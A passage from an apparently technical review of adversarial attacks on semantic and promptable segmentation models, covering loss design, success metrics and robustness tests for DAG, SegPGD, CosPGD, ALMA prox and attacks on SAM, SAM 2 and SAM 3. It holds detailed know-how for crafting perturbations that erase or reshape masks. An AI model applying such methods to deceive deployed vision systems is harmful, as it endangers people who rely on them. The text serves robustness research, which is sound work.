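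Ozbulak and colleagues set no limit on the size of the perturbation in advance. They state the problem as minimising its L2 norm, but their published update has no term that would shrink it. They describe the changes as mostly invisible, but the largest change in each image averaged 0.16 to 0.17, or more than 40 grey levels. This is over five times the usual limit of 8/255, so some pixels may well have stood out.

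ASMA may work less well with many classes. Vo and colleagues compared it with PGD on DeepLabV3, a model with 21 classes, and found that PGD reproduced the target more convincingly. They used a small batch of images and a large PGD budget of 0.1. They measured IoU with the original mask, which shows how far the output moved but not whether it reached the target. One of their reported L2 norms, about 3.5 million, cannot be right for a small batch, because it would require 192 million values even if every value moved the full 255 levels.

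### Changing the weights during the run

Pixels that an attack ignores can revert. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, observe that if an attack works only on the remaining pixels, some of those it has already changed return to their original labels after a few more steps. Their untargeted attack, SegPGD, therefore brings them back gradually. It maximises

(1 − λ) × (loss of correctly labelled pixels) + λ × (loss of wrongly labelled pixels)

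where λ = (step number − 1) / (2 × total steps). In a run of 20 steps, λ is 0 at the first step, 0.25 at the eleventh and 0.475 at the last, when the two groups count almost equally. DAG corresponds to keeping λ at 0 throughout.

Gu and colleagues compared SegPGD with PGD on PSPNet and DeepLabV3, using Pascal VOC and Cityscapes and a budget of 8/255. They report that SegPGD lowered the mean IoU further in the same number of steps, on both ordinary models and models trained to resist attacks. They also tried constant values of λ, including 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but changing λ gradually worked better. This is some evidence against fixed weights, but it may not apply to region weights, which depend on a pixel's location and not, as in SegPGD, on whether the pixel is already misclassified.

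To use SegPGD with a target mask, the attacker has to group pixels by whether they have their target label. Pixels without it get the weight 1 − λ, pixels with it get λ, and the attack minimises the loss toward the target. With the original groups, a pixel the attacker wants to preserve would have a high weight while its label was correct and a low weight once the attack had made it wrong, which is the reverse of what the attacker needs.

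The targeted loss also needs this correction less. In an untargeted attack, the cross-entropy toward the correct label has no upper limit, so a pixel that is already misclassified can keep adding to the loss as the model becomes more confident in the error. Gu and colleagues found that such pixels dominated the loss. In a targeted attack, the cross-entropy toward the target label cannot fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the prediction for a pixel approaches its target label. Pixels close to their targets can still dominate if there are enough of them, because 980 small gradients can together outweigh 20 large ones.

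SegPGD's weight jumps when a pixel changes label. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replace the jump with a smooth weight based on cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers. One list holds the pixel's class probabilities, and the other has a 1 for the desired class and 0 for the rest. The similarity is then

cos = p(t) / √(p₁² + … + p_K²)

where K is the number of classes. The untargeted attack multiplies each pixel's loss by its similarity to the correct label, so the pixels that are still right count most. The targeted version multiplies it by 1 − cos, with t as the target label, so the pixels furthest from the target count most, and it steps down the gradient instead of up.

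With two classes, when a pixel's p(t) rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its weight falls only from 0.31 to 0.28, whereas the targeted form of DAG would drop the pixel entirely. The smooth weight also suits tasks where answers aren't simply right or wrong. Agnihotri and colleagues give an example from optical flow, where a model estimates how each point moves between two video frames. With a target of no motion anywhere, PGD left parts of the original estimate intact, while CosPGD reached the target almost everywhere.

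The next table applies each kind of weight to the 1,000-pixel example, using the pixels' losses before the attack. The last column uses the sizes of the target-logit derivatives, as above. The CosPGD row assumes two classes.

| Weighting | Altered region's share of the loss | Its share of the derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 62% | 29% |
| SegPGD adapted to a target, λ = 0.25 | 83% | 55% |
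| Equal weight for each region | 99% | 95% |
| Targeted CosPGD | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Only pixels without their target label | 100% | 100% |

Giving the pixels to be changed a high share of the loss weight helps at the start of an attack but does not guarantee a good final mask, because the preserved pixels also need some weight once the perturbation begins to affect them.

### One constraint per pixel

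All these methods combine the pixels into one loss. Rony and colleagues instead treat each label as a separate condition and look for the smallest perturbation that meets them all:

minimise over δ: ‖δ‖∞

subject to: the model outputs tᵢ at every pixel i, and x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

A Cityscapes image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels has about 2.1 million such conditions. Carlini and Wagner's method finds a single constant c by repeated trials, which would be infeasible with a separate constant for every pixel. Rony and colleagues use an augmented Lagrangian method, which gives each pixel its own weight, called a multiplier, and adjusts all the multipliers automatically during one run. A multiplier grows while its pixel fails the condition and shrinks once the pixel meets it by a margin.

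The conditions use a version of the difference-of-logits ratio that compares the target's logit with those of all other classes, so a negative value does mean success. To reduce the L∞ norm, each step sets a cap and limits the magnitude of every entry of δ to it, which avoids the trouble that ordinary gradient descent has with this norm.

Some pixels may be nearly impossible to change, and their multipliers would keep growing. The attack, called ALMA prox, therefore gradually drops the most difficult 1 per cent of conditions, and it counts as successful if 99 per cent of the pixels match.

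For Pascal VOC, the target was "background" at every pixel. For Cityscapes, it was a smoothed map of the most common label at each position in the training set. The table gives the median L∞ norm in grey levels, counting a failed attack as 255. The PGD row comes from a search for the smallest budget that worked.

| Targeted attack | Pascal VOC, DeepLabV3+ | Cityscapes, DeepLabV3+ | Cityscapes, SegFormer |
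|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the plain sum of cross-entropies | 0.37 | 3.49 | 1.87 |
| DAG, targeted | 4.21 | 11.34 | 9.82 |
| ALMA prox | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.65 |

ALMA prox found the smallest perturbations, but the plain sum did much better than DAG. This shows that the plain sum can work well, at least when the target covers the whole picture and has no small region that the attack could neglect. It does not prove that leaving out pixels is a bad idea, because DAG also accumulates steps without trying to keep the total perturbation small.

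The untargeted results support the point about the missing upper limit. On DeepLabV3+ and Pascal VOC, PGD with cross-entropy needed a median of 80 grey levels to make 99 per cent of the pixels wrong. With the difference-of-logits ratio, which does not grow with the model's confidence in the same way, it needed 7. In the targeted attack, cross-entropy did better, needing 0.37 compared with 0.62 for the ratio.

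For a classifier, an untargeted attack never needs a larger perturbation than a targeted one, provided both attacks find the smallest perturbation that works. This does not hold for masks, because an untargeted attack must make nearly every pixel wrong, while a target mask usually keeps some correct labels. On DeepLabV3+, ALMA prox needed 0.32 grey levels for the untargeted attack on Pascal VOC and 0.25 for the targeted one. On Cityscapes, it needed 0.24 for the untargeted attack and 1.15 for the targeted one.

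Rounding to whole grey levels would erase a perturbation that changes no value by more than 0.25 levels. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that none of the attacks they compared produces valid 8-bit images, so the smallest distances measure the model's sensitivity more than a practical threat.

### Three ways to count success

Researchers can score a partly correct mask by the share of all pixels that have their target label (pixel agreement), by that share within each region, or by the intersection over union (IoU) of the object in the output and the object in the target mask.

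Suppose an object covers 20 pixels of a 1,000-pixel picture, and the attacker wants the model to predict an object of the same size in a different place. The altered region is then 40 pixels, 20 to erase and 20 to add.

| Result | Pixel agreement | Altered region | Preserved region | IoU with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 96% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Original erased, nothing added | 98% | 50% | 100% | 0 |
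| Target added, original still there | 98% | 50% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Object moved, 20 stray pixels elsewhere | 98% | 100% | 97.9% | 0.5 |
| Object moved cleanly | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

If the attack adds the target but fails to erase an original of equal area, the two masks share 20 pixels and together cover 40, so the IoU is 20/40, or 0.5. This is true at any size, as long as the objects do not overlap. The attack has drawn the new object perfectly and left the old one untouched, so an IoU of 0.5 here does not indicate partial control over the object's outline.

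Three different failures all have 98 per cent pixel agreement. IoU separates one of them from the other two, and the region-wise figures separate the stray pixels from the incomplete edits. To distinguish erasing from adding, the tester has to report the erased and added parts of the altered region separately.

IoU is also unsuitable when the target is an empty mask, because it is 0 if even one object pixel remains and undefined (0/0) if the attack succeeds completely. The share of object pixels erased and the share of other pixels preserved are together a better measure.

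Rony and colleagues avoid mean IoU because it gives small classes as much weight as large ones and does not show how many of the conditions an attack has met. Their 99 per cent threshold has a similar weakness for local edits. In the earlier example, where the attacker wants to relabel 20 pixels of 1,000, an attack that relabels only ten of them and leaves all other labels unchanged reaches 99 per cent. If the region to be relabelled covers less than 1 per cent of the picture, the original image passes with no perturbation. The most difficult 1 per cent of conditions, which ALMA prox comes to exclude, could also be the pixels the attacker cares about.

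### Segmentation models thought to be robust

Some segmentation models trained on adversarial examples looked robust mainly because the attacks used to test them were too short. Gu and colleagues trained PSPNet on Cityscapes with three-step PGD and then attacked it at 8/255. Its mean IoU was 28.79 per cent after ten steps of PGD, 17.3 after 20, 9.29 after 40 and 3.95 after 100. The same network trained with three-step SegPGD still had 13.04 per cent after 100 steps. When training used seven steps instead, the PGD and SegPGD models scored almost the same, at 22.8 and 23.13 per cent.

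Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, used a wider set of attacks. They also tested PSPNet on Cityscapes, with an L∞ budget of 0.03. One of their models was trained with DDC-AT, a published method that mixes ordinary and adversarial images in equal numbers. The figures below are mean IoU in per cent. The last column gives the result when the most damaging attack is used for each image.

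| Training | No attack | PGD, 6 steps | PGD, 120 steps | Worst of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 2.1 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| DDC-AT, half adversarial | 71.70 | 28.70 | 14.28 | 0.51 |
| PGD, half adversarial | 69.00 | 25.80 | 14.66 | 0.68 |
| PGD, all adversarial | 42.47 | 19.01 | 11.32 | 10.13 |
| CIRA+, all adversarial | 54.88 | 18.41 | 11.04 | 9.60 |

Halmosi and Jelasity's CIRA+ attack broke the half-adversarial models. It raises the usual cross-entropy while pushing the network's internal features toward a random vector. After 120 steps, DDC-AT's mean IoU was 0.53 per cent under CIRA+, compared with 14.28 per cent under PGD. Halmosi and Jelasity hypothesize that training on half-adversarial batches causes gradient masking, as defensive distillation did for classifiers.

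Models trained only on adversarial pictures kept about 5 to 10 per cent, but they did poorly on unmodified pictures, where the most robust of them had a mean IoU of only 42.47 per cent. The perturbations were also fairly visible. Halmosi and Jelasity say people begin to notice them at about 0.015, half the budget they tested.

No single attack was best against every model. ALMA prox often failed to reach 99 per cent error on the half-adversarial models, where the older and generally weaker DAG did better. Gu and colleagues also used half ordinary and half adversarial pictures to train their models with SegPGD, but Halmosi and Jelasity could not include SegPGD because its code was not yet public. The 23.13 per cent is therefore best read as an upper limit on that model's robustness.

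Those evaluations were untargeted, but Rony and colleagues also ran their targeted attack on DeepLabV3 models trained with DDC-AT. To match 99 per cent of the target mask, the attack needed a median perturbation of 0.52 grey levels on Pascal VOC and 3.64 on Cityscapes. Both are less than half the usual limit of eight.

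## Masks that depend on a prompt

A promptable segmentation model takes a picture and a prompt, and can return a different mask for each prompt on the same picture. The best-known example is Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), released in 2023, where the prompt is usually a point or a box. An attacker can alter the picture but does not control where the user clicks, and may not know the location in advance.

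### One score per pixel

SAM has three parts. The image encoder, a transformer, turns the picture into features. The prompt encoder turns the point or box into numbers, and the mask decoder combines the two results:

scores = D( E(x), P(prompt) )

where E is the image encoder, P the prompt encoder and D the mask decoder. The output is one score s for each pixel. If the score is positive, the pixel belongs to the mask. Otherwise it belongs to the background.

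SAM outlines objects without labeling them, so it has no "ostrich" logit and cross-entropy toward "ostrich" has no direct meaning. An attack can instead treat "object" and "background" as two classes and use cross-entropy between them, as some later attacks do, but *Attack-SAM* (Zhang and colleagues) works directly with SAM's scores.

The general problem becomes

minimise over δ: loss( D( E(x + δ), P(prompt) ), target mask )

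with the usual budget on δ. The target mask now belongs to a particular prompt. A perturbation that gives the chosen mask when the user clicks on the dog's head may fail when the user clicks on its tail.

### Squared error with a floor

For their basic attack, Zhang and colleagues wanted to remove the mask, so every score had to become negative. They also wanted high scores to count for more than low ones, and they wanted the scores to end well below zero, where small random effects could not make them positive again. Squared error to a negative number does all this:

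loss = Σ (sᵢ + 10)²

They chose −10 because background pixels often have scores of about that size.

Squared error has a drawback, which is that it also penalises a score for being too low. A pixel at −16 is safely in the background, but its loss is 36, and gradient descent tries to raise it to −10. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace any score below −10 with −10 before computing the loss:

loss = Σ ( max(sᵢ, −10) + 10 )²

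| Score | Squared error | Its gradient | Clipped squared error | Its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (object) | 324 | 36 | 324 | 36 |
| −2 | 64 | 16 | 64 | 16 |
| −16 | 36 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong-way gradient matters because all the pixels share one perturbation. Suppose that, partway through an attack, 100 pixels still have scores of 8, 300 have fallen to −16, and one colour value affects all 400 scores equally. With plain squared error, the gradients are 100 × 36 and 300 × (−12), which sum to zero, so the attack doesn't change that colour value even though the object is still in the mask. With clipping, the sum is 3,600, so the attack changes the colour value and lowers all 400 scores.

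Clipping limits how far the attack pushes each pixel, as κ does in Carlini and Wagner's margin loss. If we read a pixel's score as the object's logit minus the background's, the attack pushes the pixel past the boundary by 10 and then stops. The squared version differs in that it pushes hardest on the pixels with the highest scores.

The experiment used randomly chosen point prompts and a budget of 8/255. Zhang and colleagues measured the average IoU between the masks before and after the attack, which is 1 if nothing changes:

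| Loss | One step | Ten steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.4868 | 0.1639 |
| Clipped squared error | 0.4807 | 0.0487 |

After one step, the two losses give almost the same result, because a single step rarely pushes scores below −10. After ten steps, plain squared error leaves more than three times as much overlap as the other loss. An average overlap of 0.0487 could mean that a small part of every mask remained or that about one mask in twenty remained whole.

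These results assume that the attacker knows the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues made the perturbation with one point and tested it with another, the IoU was 0.4234. They suggest that the perturbation acts mainly near the point used to make it, because SAM segments an object there. Summing the loss over 100 points lowered the IoU at new points to 0.1247, and using 400 points lowered it only slightly further, to 0.0971.

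They also tried pictures perturbed to fool an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Some of SAM's masks disappeared and many remained.

### Drawn, shifted and borrowed masks

The same loss can add pixels to a mask if it clips the scores from above instead of below. With a positive number c in place of −10, the attack minimises Σ ( min(sᵢ, c) − c )², which raises every score below c. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the mask grows until it covers the whole picture.

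An attacker who can add pixels to the mask and remove them can aim for any shape, by using the loss that adds pixels inside the target mask and the loss that removes them outside it. Besides using the drawn circles and squares and the cow outline as targets, Zhang and colleagues moved an object's own mask to another place and flipped it horizontally or vertically. In each case they made one version that kept the original mask and one that removed it. They found that moving a mask was harder than copying it, because the attack also has to erase the original.

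Another target was the mask that SAM gives for a different point in the same picture. When the point was on a dog, SAM's mask for the altered picture included a person's legs but still contained part of the dog. The attack may have been too weak, as Zhang and colleagues assume. The prompt may also be a reason, since the point still lies on the dog and the attacker cannot move it.

The evidence for all these chosen masks consists of one or two example pictures for each kind of target, with no IoU between the output and the target mask. Zhang and colleagues write that the attack can produce the desired mask "properly in most cases", but concede that small stray patches often appear elsewhere. The pictures show that such masks are possible within a small budget, but not how often the attack succeeds or how much of the preserved region it damages.

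### A hundred prompts at once

Zheng and colleagues put a number on a chosen mask. Their attacker starts with a picture x and a target picture, and wants SAM to give x + δ the mask that it gives the target picture at the same point. Each prompt therefore has its own target mask. They write Tₖ for a map that is 40 wherever SAM's score for the target picture is positive at prompt k, and −10 elsewhere, and solve

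minimise over δ: Σₖ ‖ SAM(promptₖ, x + δ) − Tₖ ‖²

This squared error is not clipped. A pixel that should be in the mask still adds 900 to the loss when its score is already 10, while a pixel that should be outside the mask adds only 400 at the same score. The attack therefore keeps raising the scores of pixels that are already correct. Zheng and colleagues do not test a clipped version.

The experiments used 100 pictures from SA-1B, SAM's own dataset, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested each perturbation at 64 random points. A perturbation trained on a single point overfitted to that point. Training on more points improved the results at new points but lowered the IoU at the training points, because one perturbation had to work for all the prompts. With 100 training points, the average IoU with the target masks was 57.57 per cent at those points and 47.03 per cent at new ones.

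The gap between the results at training points and at new points should close as the number of training points grows, since the training points then better represent all points. But part of the gap would close because the training result falls, not because the result at new points rises. Zheng and colleagues reason that the result at new points cannot exceed the training result for an unlimited number of points, and the training result was falling as points were added.

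Mask removal is an easier test of averaging over prompts, because the target is an empty mask for every prompt. When the target mask depends on the prompt, a hundred points can require dozens of different shapes, and box prompts would add more.

### Matching the features of another picture

The way out that Zheng and colleagues found follows from SAM's structure. The picture affects the output only through E(x). If the altered picture had exactly the same features as the target picture, the decoder would receive the same input for both, and the masks would agree for every possible point and box. So they leave out the decoder and solve

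minimise over δ: ‖ E(x + δ) − E(x_target) ‖²

The prompt has dropped out because the image encoder never sees it. (The printed formula still lists the prompt among the encoder's inputs, where it has no effect.)

This raised the IoU to 75.71 per cent. The choice of loss made little difference. Cosine similarity gave 74.52 per cent, and the Huber loss, which is less sensitive to large errors, gave 75.48 per cent. Feature matching also beat the 57.57 per cent that the earlier attack reached on its own training prompts. Poor generalisation to new prompts therefore cannot fully explain the earlier attack's weakness, because it did not find the best perturbation even for its training prompts.

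The two formulas are related but do not have the same objective, although Zheng and colleagues say they do. Equal features guarantee equal masks, but the masks can match at 100 points even when the features differ.

 

The attacker now targets the features of a whole picture instead of a single mask, and gets the masks that go with that picture at every prompt. The attacker can therefore no longer choose an arbitrary shape, such as a square where the dog should be. This method also has no preserved region. To keep SAM's output for the left half of a photograph, the attacker would need a target picture that matches the photograph there, which Zheng and colleagues did not try.

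A perturbation within the budget can only bring the features close to the target's. The guarantee then no longer holds, because the loss weights all features equally, while the decoder may depend on some much more than others.

### Larger models and a missing baseline

SAM comes in three sizes, which share a decoder design but differ in the size of the image encoder. Zheng and colleagues made their perturbations on the smallest, SAM-B, and tested them on SAM-L and SAM-H. Plain feature matching reached an IoU of only 26.36 per cent on SAM-L and 22.78 per cent on SAM-H.

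A second loss term is meant to improve transfer. To compute it, the attacker mixes the altered picture with another picture and measures which of the two the mixture's features resemble more. The longer plain feature matching ran, the less the altered picture dominated such mixtures, which was taken as a sign that its features were fragile. The second term therefore favors altered pictures that dominate the mixture. In the final version, the other picture is a random crop of the original photograph, so the attacker needs no further images.

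With this term, the results on the larger models depended on the budget as follows:

| Budget | IoU with target, SAM-L | IoU with target, SAM-H |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 22.03% | 20.07% |
| 8/255 | 30.92% | 26.58% |
| 12/255 | 38.14% | 31.57% |
| 16/255 | 41.73% | 35.17% |

Smoothing the gradients as well, a standard technique from work on classifiers, raised the figures at 8/255 to 33.53 and 30.16 per cent.

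None of the tables gives the IoU before the attack, which is unlikely to be zero. SAM outlines something around the point in both pictures, so the two masks usually overlap near it. If the original mask covers 10,000 pixels and lies inside a target mask of 40,000, the IoU is already 25 per cent. That is close to the 26.58 per cent on SAM-H, so it is unclear how much of this figure the attack produced.

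In the sweep over budgets, the IoU rises by 19.7 points on SAM-L and 15.1 on SAM-H between 4/255 and 16/255. If the weakest attack did not push the IoU below its unattacked level, the strongest one raised it by at least that much. A test with the extra term at ten times its usual weight also gives some indication of the baseline, as the IoU fell to 14.24 and 13.33 per cent. But that perturbation may itself have damaged the masks, so the IoU on the original picture would still need to be measured.

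### SAM 2 and its memory

SAM 2 extends SAM to video. The user gives a prompt, usually on the first frame, and the model tracks the object through the remaining frames. It stores features from earlier frames in a memory bank and uses them to segment each new frame.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vanish into Thin Air*, looked for a single perturbation that works on every frame of every video. For each prompt, their problem is

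minimise over δ: average over frames i of IoU( SAM2(xᵢ + δ, prompt), correct maskᵢ )

The attack here succeeds if it produces any wrong mask, as it did under the IoU measure in *Attack-SAM*. Unlike the formula for a single image, the video formula averages over frames, and each frame's output depends on the frames before it.

That dependence partly protects the model. DarkSAM, an older attack, caused a relative drop in accuracy of 98 per cent on the original SAM but only 22 per cent on SAM 2. Perturbing one frame in the middle of a video did little, because the memory still held clean features of the object. Perturbing the earlier frames harmed the current frame's segmentation noticeably more.

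Zhou and colleagues therefore combine three terms. The first uses cross-entropy to push object pixels toward the background, the second drives each frame's features away from their original values, and the third makes the features of successive frames dissimilar. The text makes these aims clear, but the signs in the printed formulas are inconsistent. Minimising the sum would achieve the first aim but make the features in the other two terms more alike, while maximising it would achieve the other two aims but work against the first.

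*Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (Shen, Liu and Ding, 2026) explains why removing the mask from the first frame may not be enough. A pixel is outside the mask whether its score is −0.5 or −10, but the model builds its memory from the scores before it turns them into a yes-or-no mask. Traces of the object can therefore survive an empty mask and let the model find the object again later.

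Their overall objective is to maximise the difference between the masks before and after the attack, summed over all frames, so it too accepts any wrong mask. For the first frame, however, they minimise

‖m′ − m₀‖² + exp( −10 ‖m′ − m‖² )

where m is the memory of the original frame, m′ the memory of the altered one, and m₀ the memory that the model would store if the mask were empty. Both distances are averages over the entries. The second term only asks m′ to move away from m, but the first has a definite target, the memory of a frame with no object. In later frames, where the user gives no prompt, the attack instead evens out the features across the picture so that no place stands out.

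The memory depends very little on the kind of prompt. Shen and colleagues compared the features SAM 3 computes when the user marks the same object with a mask, a point or a box. The cosine similarity between these features ranged from 0.61 to 0.86 in the decoder and was at least 0.98 in the memory. This helps explain why the attacker again does not need the prompt. A perturbation made with mask prompts worked about as well with points and boxes.

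### SAM 3 and the presence score

SAM 3 accepts a short noun phrase, such as "yellow bus", and outlines every object that fits it. It first has to decide whether the picture contains any. For each candidate mask the model computes

score = σ(ℓ) × σ(r)

where ℓ is the candidate's own logit, r is a presence logit for the phrase as a whole, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a logit into a probability. If both logits are 3, the score is 0.91. If r falls to −1, the score falls to 0.26. With a threshold of 0.5 the model then discards the candidate, even if its outline is still perfect. Since r is the same for all candidates, lowering it can make every bus in the picture disappear at once.

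Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, state that their objective is untargeted. They look for one perturbation that minimises the agreement between the outputs before and after the attack, averaged over pairs of a picture and a phrase that fits it:

minimise over δ: average over (x, q) of agreement( SAM3(x + δ, q), SAM3(x, q) )

where q is the phrase. In practice they lower the highest scores, shrink the masks, reduce their overlap with the original ones and disturb the image features.

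More phrases per training picture made the attack stronger, as more points did for the original SAM. The unattacked model scored 59.43 on mask AP, a standard measure of how well a model detects and outlines objects. The attack lowered this score to 46.00 with one phrase per training picture and to 18.73 with four. Using four phrases from other pictures lowered it to 27.71, so part of the benefit comes from phrases that fit the picture.

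Wang and colleagues describe the presence score as a new weakness, which their results only partly support. Attacking the presence logit alone left mask AP at 57.34. Attacking the candidates' logits alone lowered it to 37.45, and attacking the product of the two lowered it to 18.73.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, replace the average over prompts with the worst case:

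minimise over δ: maximum over prompts of L( SAM3(x + δ, prompt) )

summed over frames and over text, point and box prompts. An average can hide a prompt that still works. If the loss is 1 for two prompts and 10 for a third, the average is 4, the same as if all three were at 4, but the maximum is 10 in the first case and 4 in the second. To find difficult prompts, they had a language model suggest similar phrases, tried several points on each object and enlarged the boxes, and kept whichever prompt gave the strongest response.

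They call L "the segmentation loss". If this were the usual loss toward the correct mask, minimising it would help the model, so L has to measure how much of the object the model still finds. The losses they actually use do so. One of them is

(r − τ)², with τ = log(0.01/0.99) ≈ −4.6

which pulls the presence probability toward 1 per cent. This has the same form as the unclipped loss from *Attack-SAM*, applied to one presence score instead of a score for each pixel. Its target is definite, namely that the model should report the object as absent, but that is still not a chosen mask.

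### Wrong masks with a baseline

Unlike the 2023 work on target pictures, the papers on SAM 2 and SAM 3 report results for unattacked inputs:

| Attack and budget | Model and prompt | What the objective seeks | Measure | Unattacked | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 2025, 10/255 | SAM 2, point, three video sets | Any wrong mask | IoU | Above 76% on average | 34% to 42% |
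| Shen and colleagues, 10/255 | SAM 3, mask, DAVIS videos | Any wrong mask | Overlap and boundary accuracy | 92.2 | 8.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, 8/255 | SAM 3, text, five image sets | Any wrong or missing mask | Mask AP | 59.43 | 18.73 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026, 10/255 | SAM 3, text, SA-CO videos | No object found | IoU | 68.48% | 0.00% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026, 10/255 | SAM 3, box, YouTube videos | No object found | IoU | 88.28% | 39.62% |

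The last two rows suggest that box prompts are harder to defeat than text prompts, and Zhou and colleagues had the same impression from their experiments. A box gives the model the object's location and size, which the model has to work out for itself when the prompt is a phrase. But Zhou and colleagues also trained the perturbation on SA-CO, so the text result had the advantage of familiar data.

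Comparisons between attacks depend heavily on how long each one trains. Both 2026 papers on text prompts retrained the 2025 attack on SAM 3 and tested it on images. In Wang and colleagues' test it hardly worked, lowering mask AP from 59.43 to 56.82. Zhou and colleagues, who had developed the attack, found that it lowered average IoU from 81.65 to 11.58 per cent. The two tests used different measures and budgets, and also different amounts of training. Wang and colleagues used 100 pictures once each, with two updates per picture, while Zhou and colleagues used 1,500 frames for 15 rounds. The same caution applies to the cross-prompt attack from *Robust SAM* (2025), which lowered mask AP to 47.54 after Wang and colleagues retrained it on the same 100 pictures.

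Making SAM 3 outline something that is not in the picture would be closer to a targeted attack, but Wang and colleagues do not study this. Their loss could not be used for it, because the loss is designed to destroy an original mask, and a phrase that matches nothing in the picture has no original mask. The attacker would have to raise the phrase's presence score, raise one candidate above the threshold, give that candidate the chosen shape, and keep all the others below the threshold.
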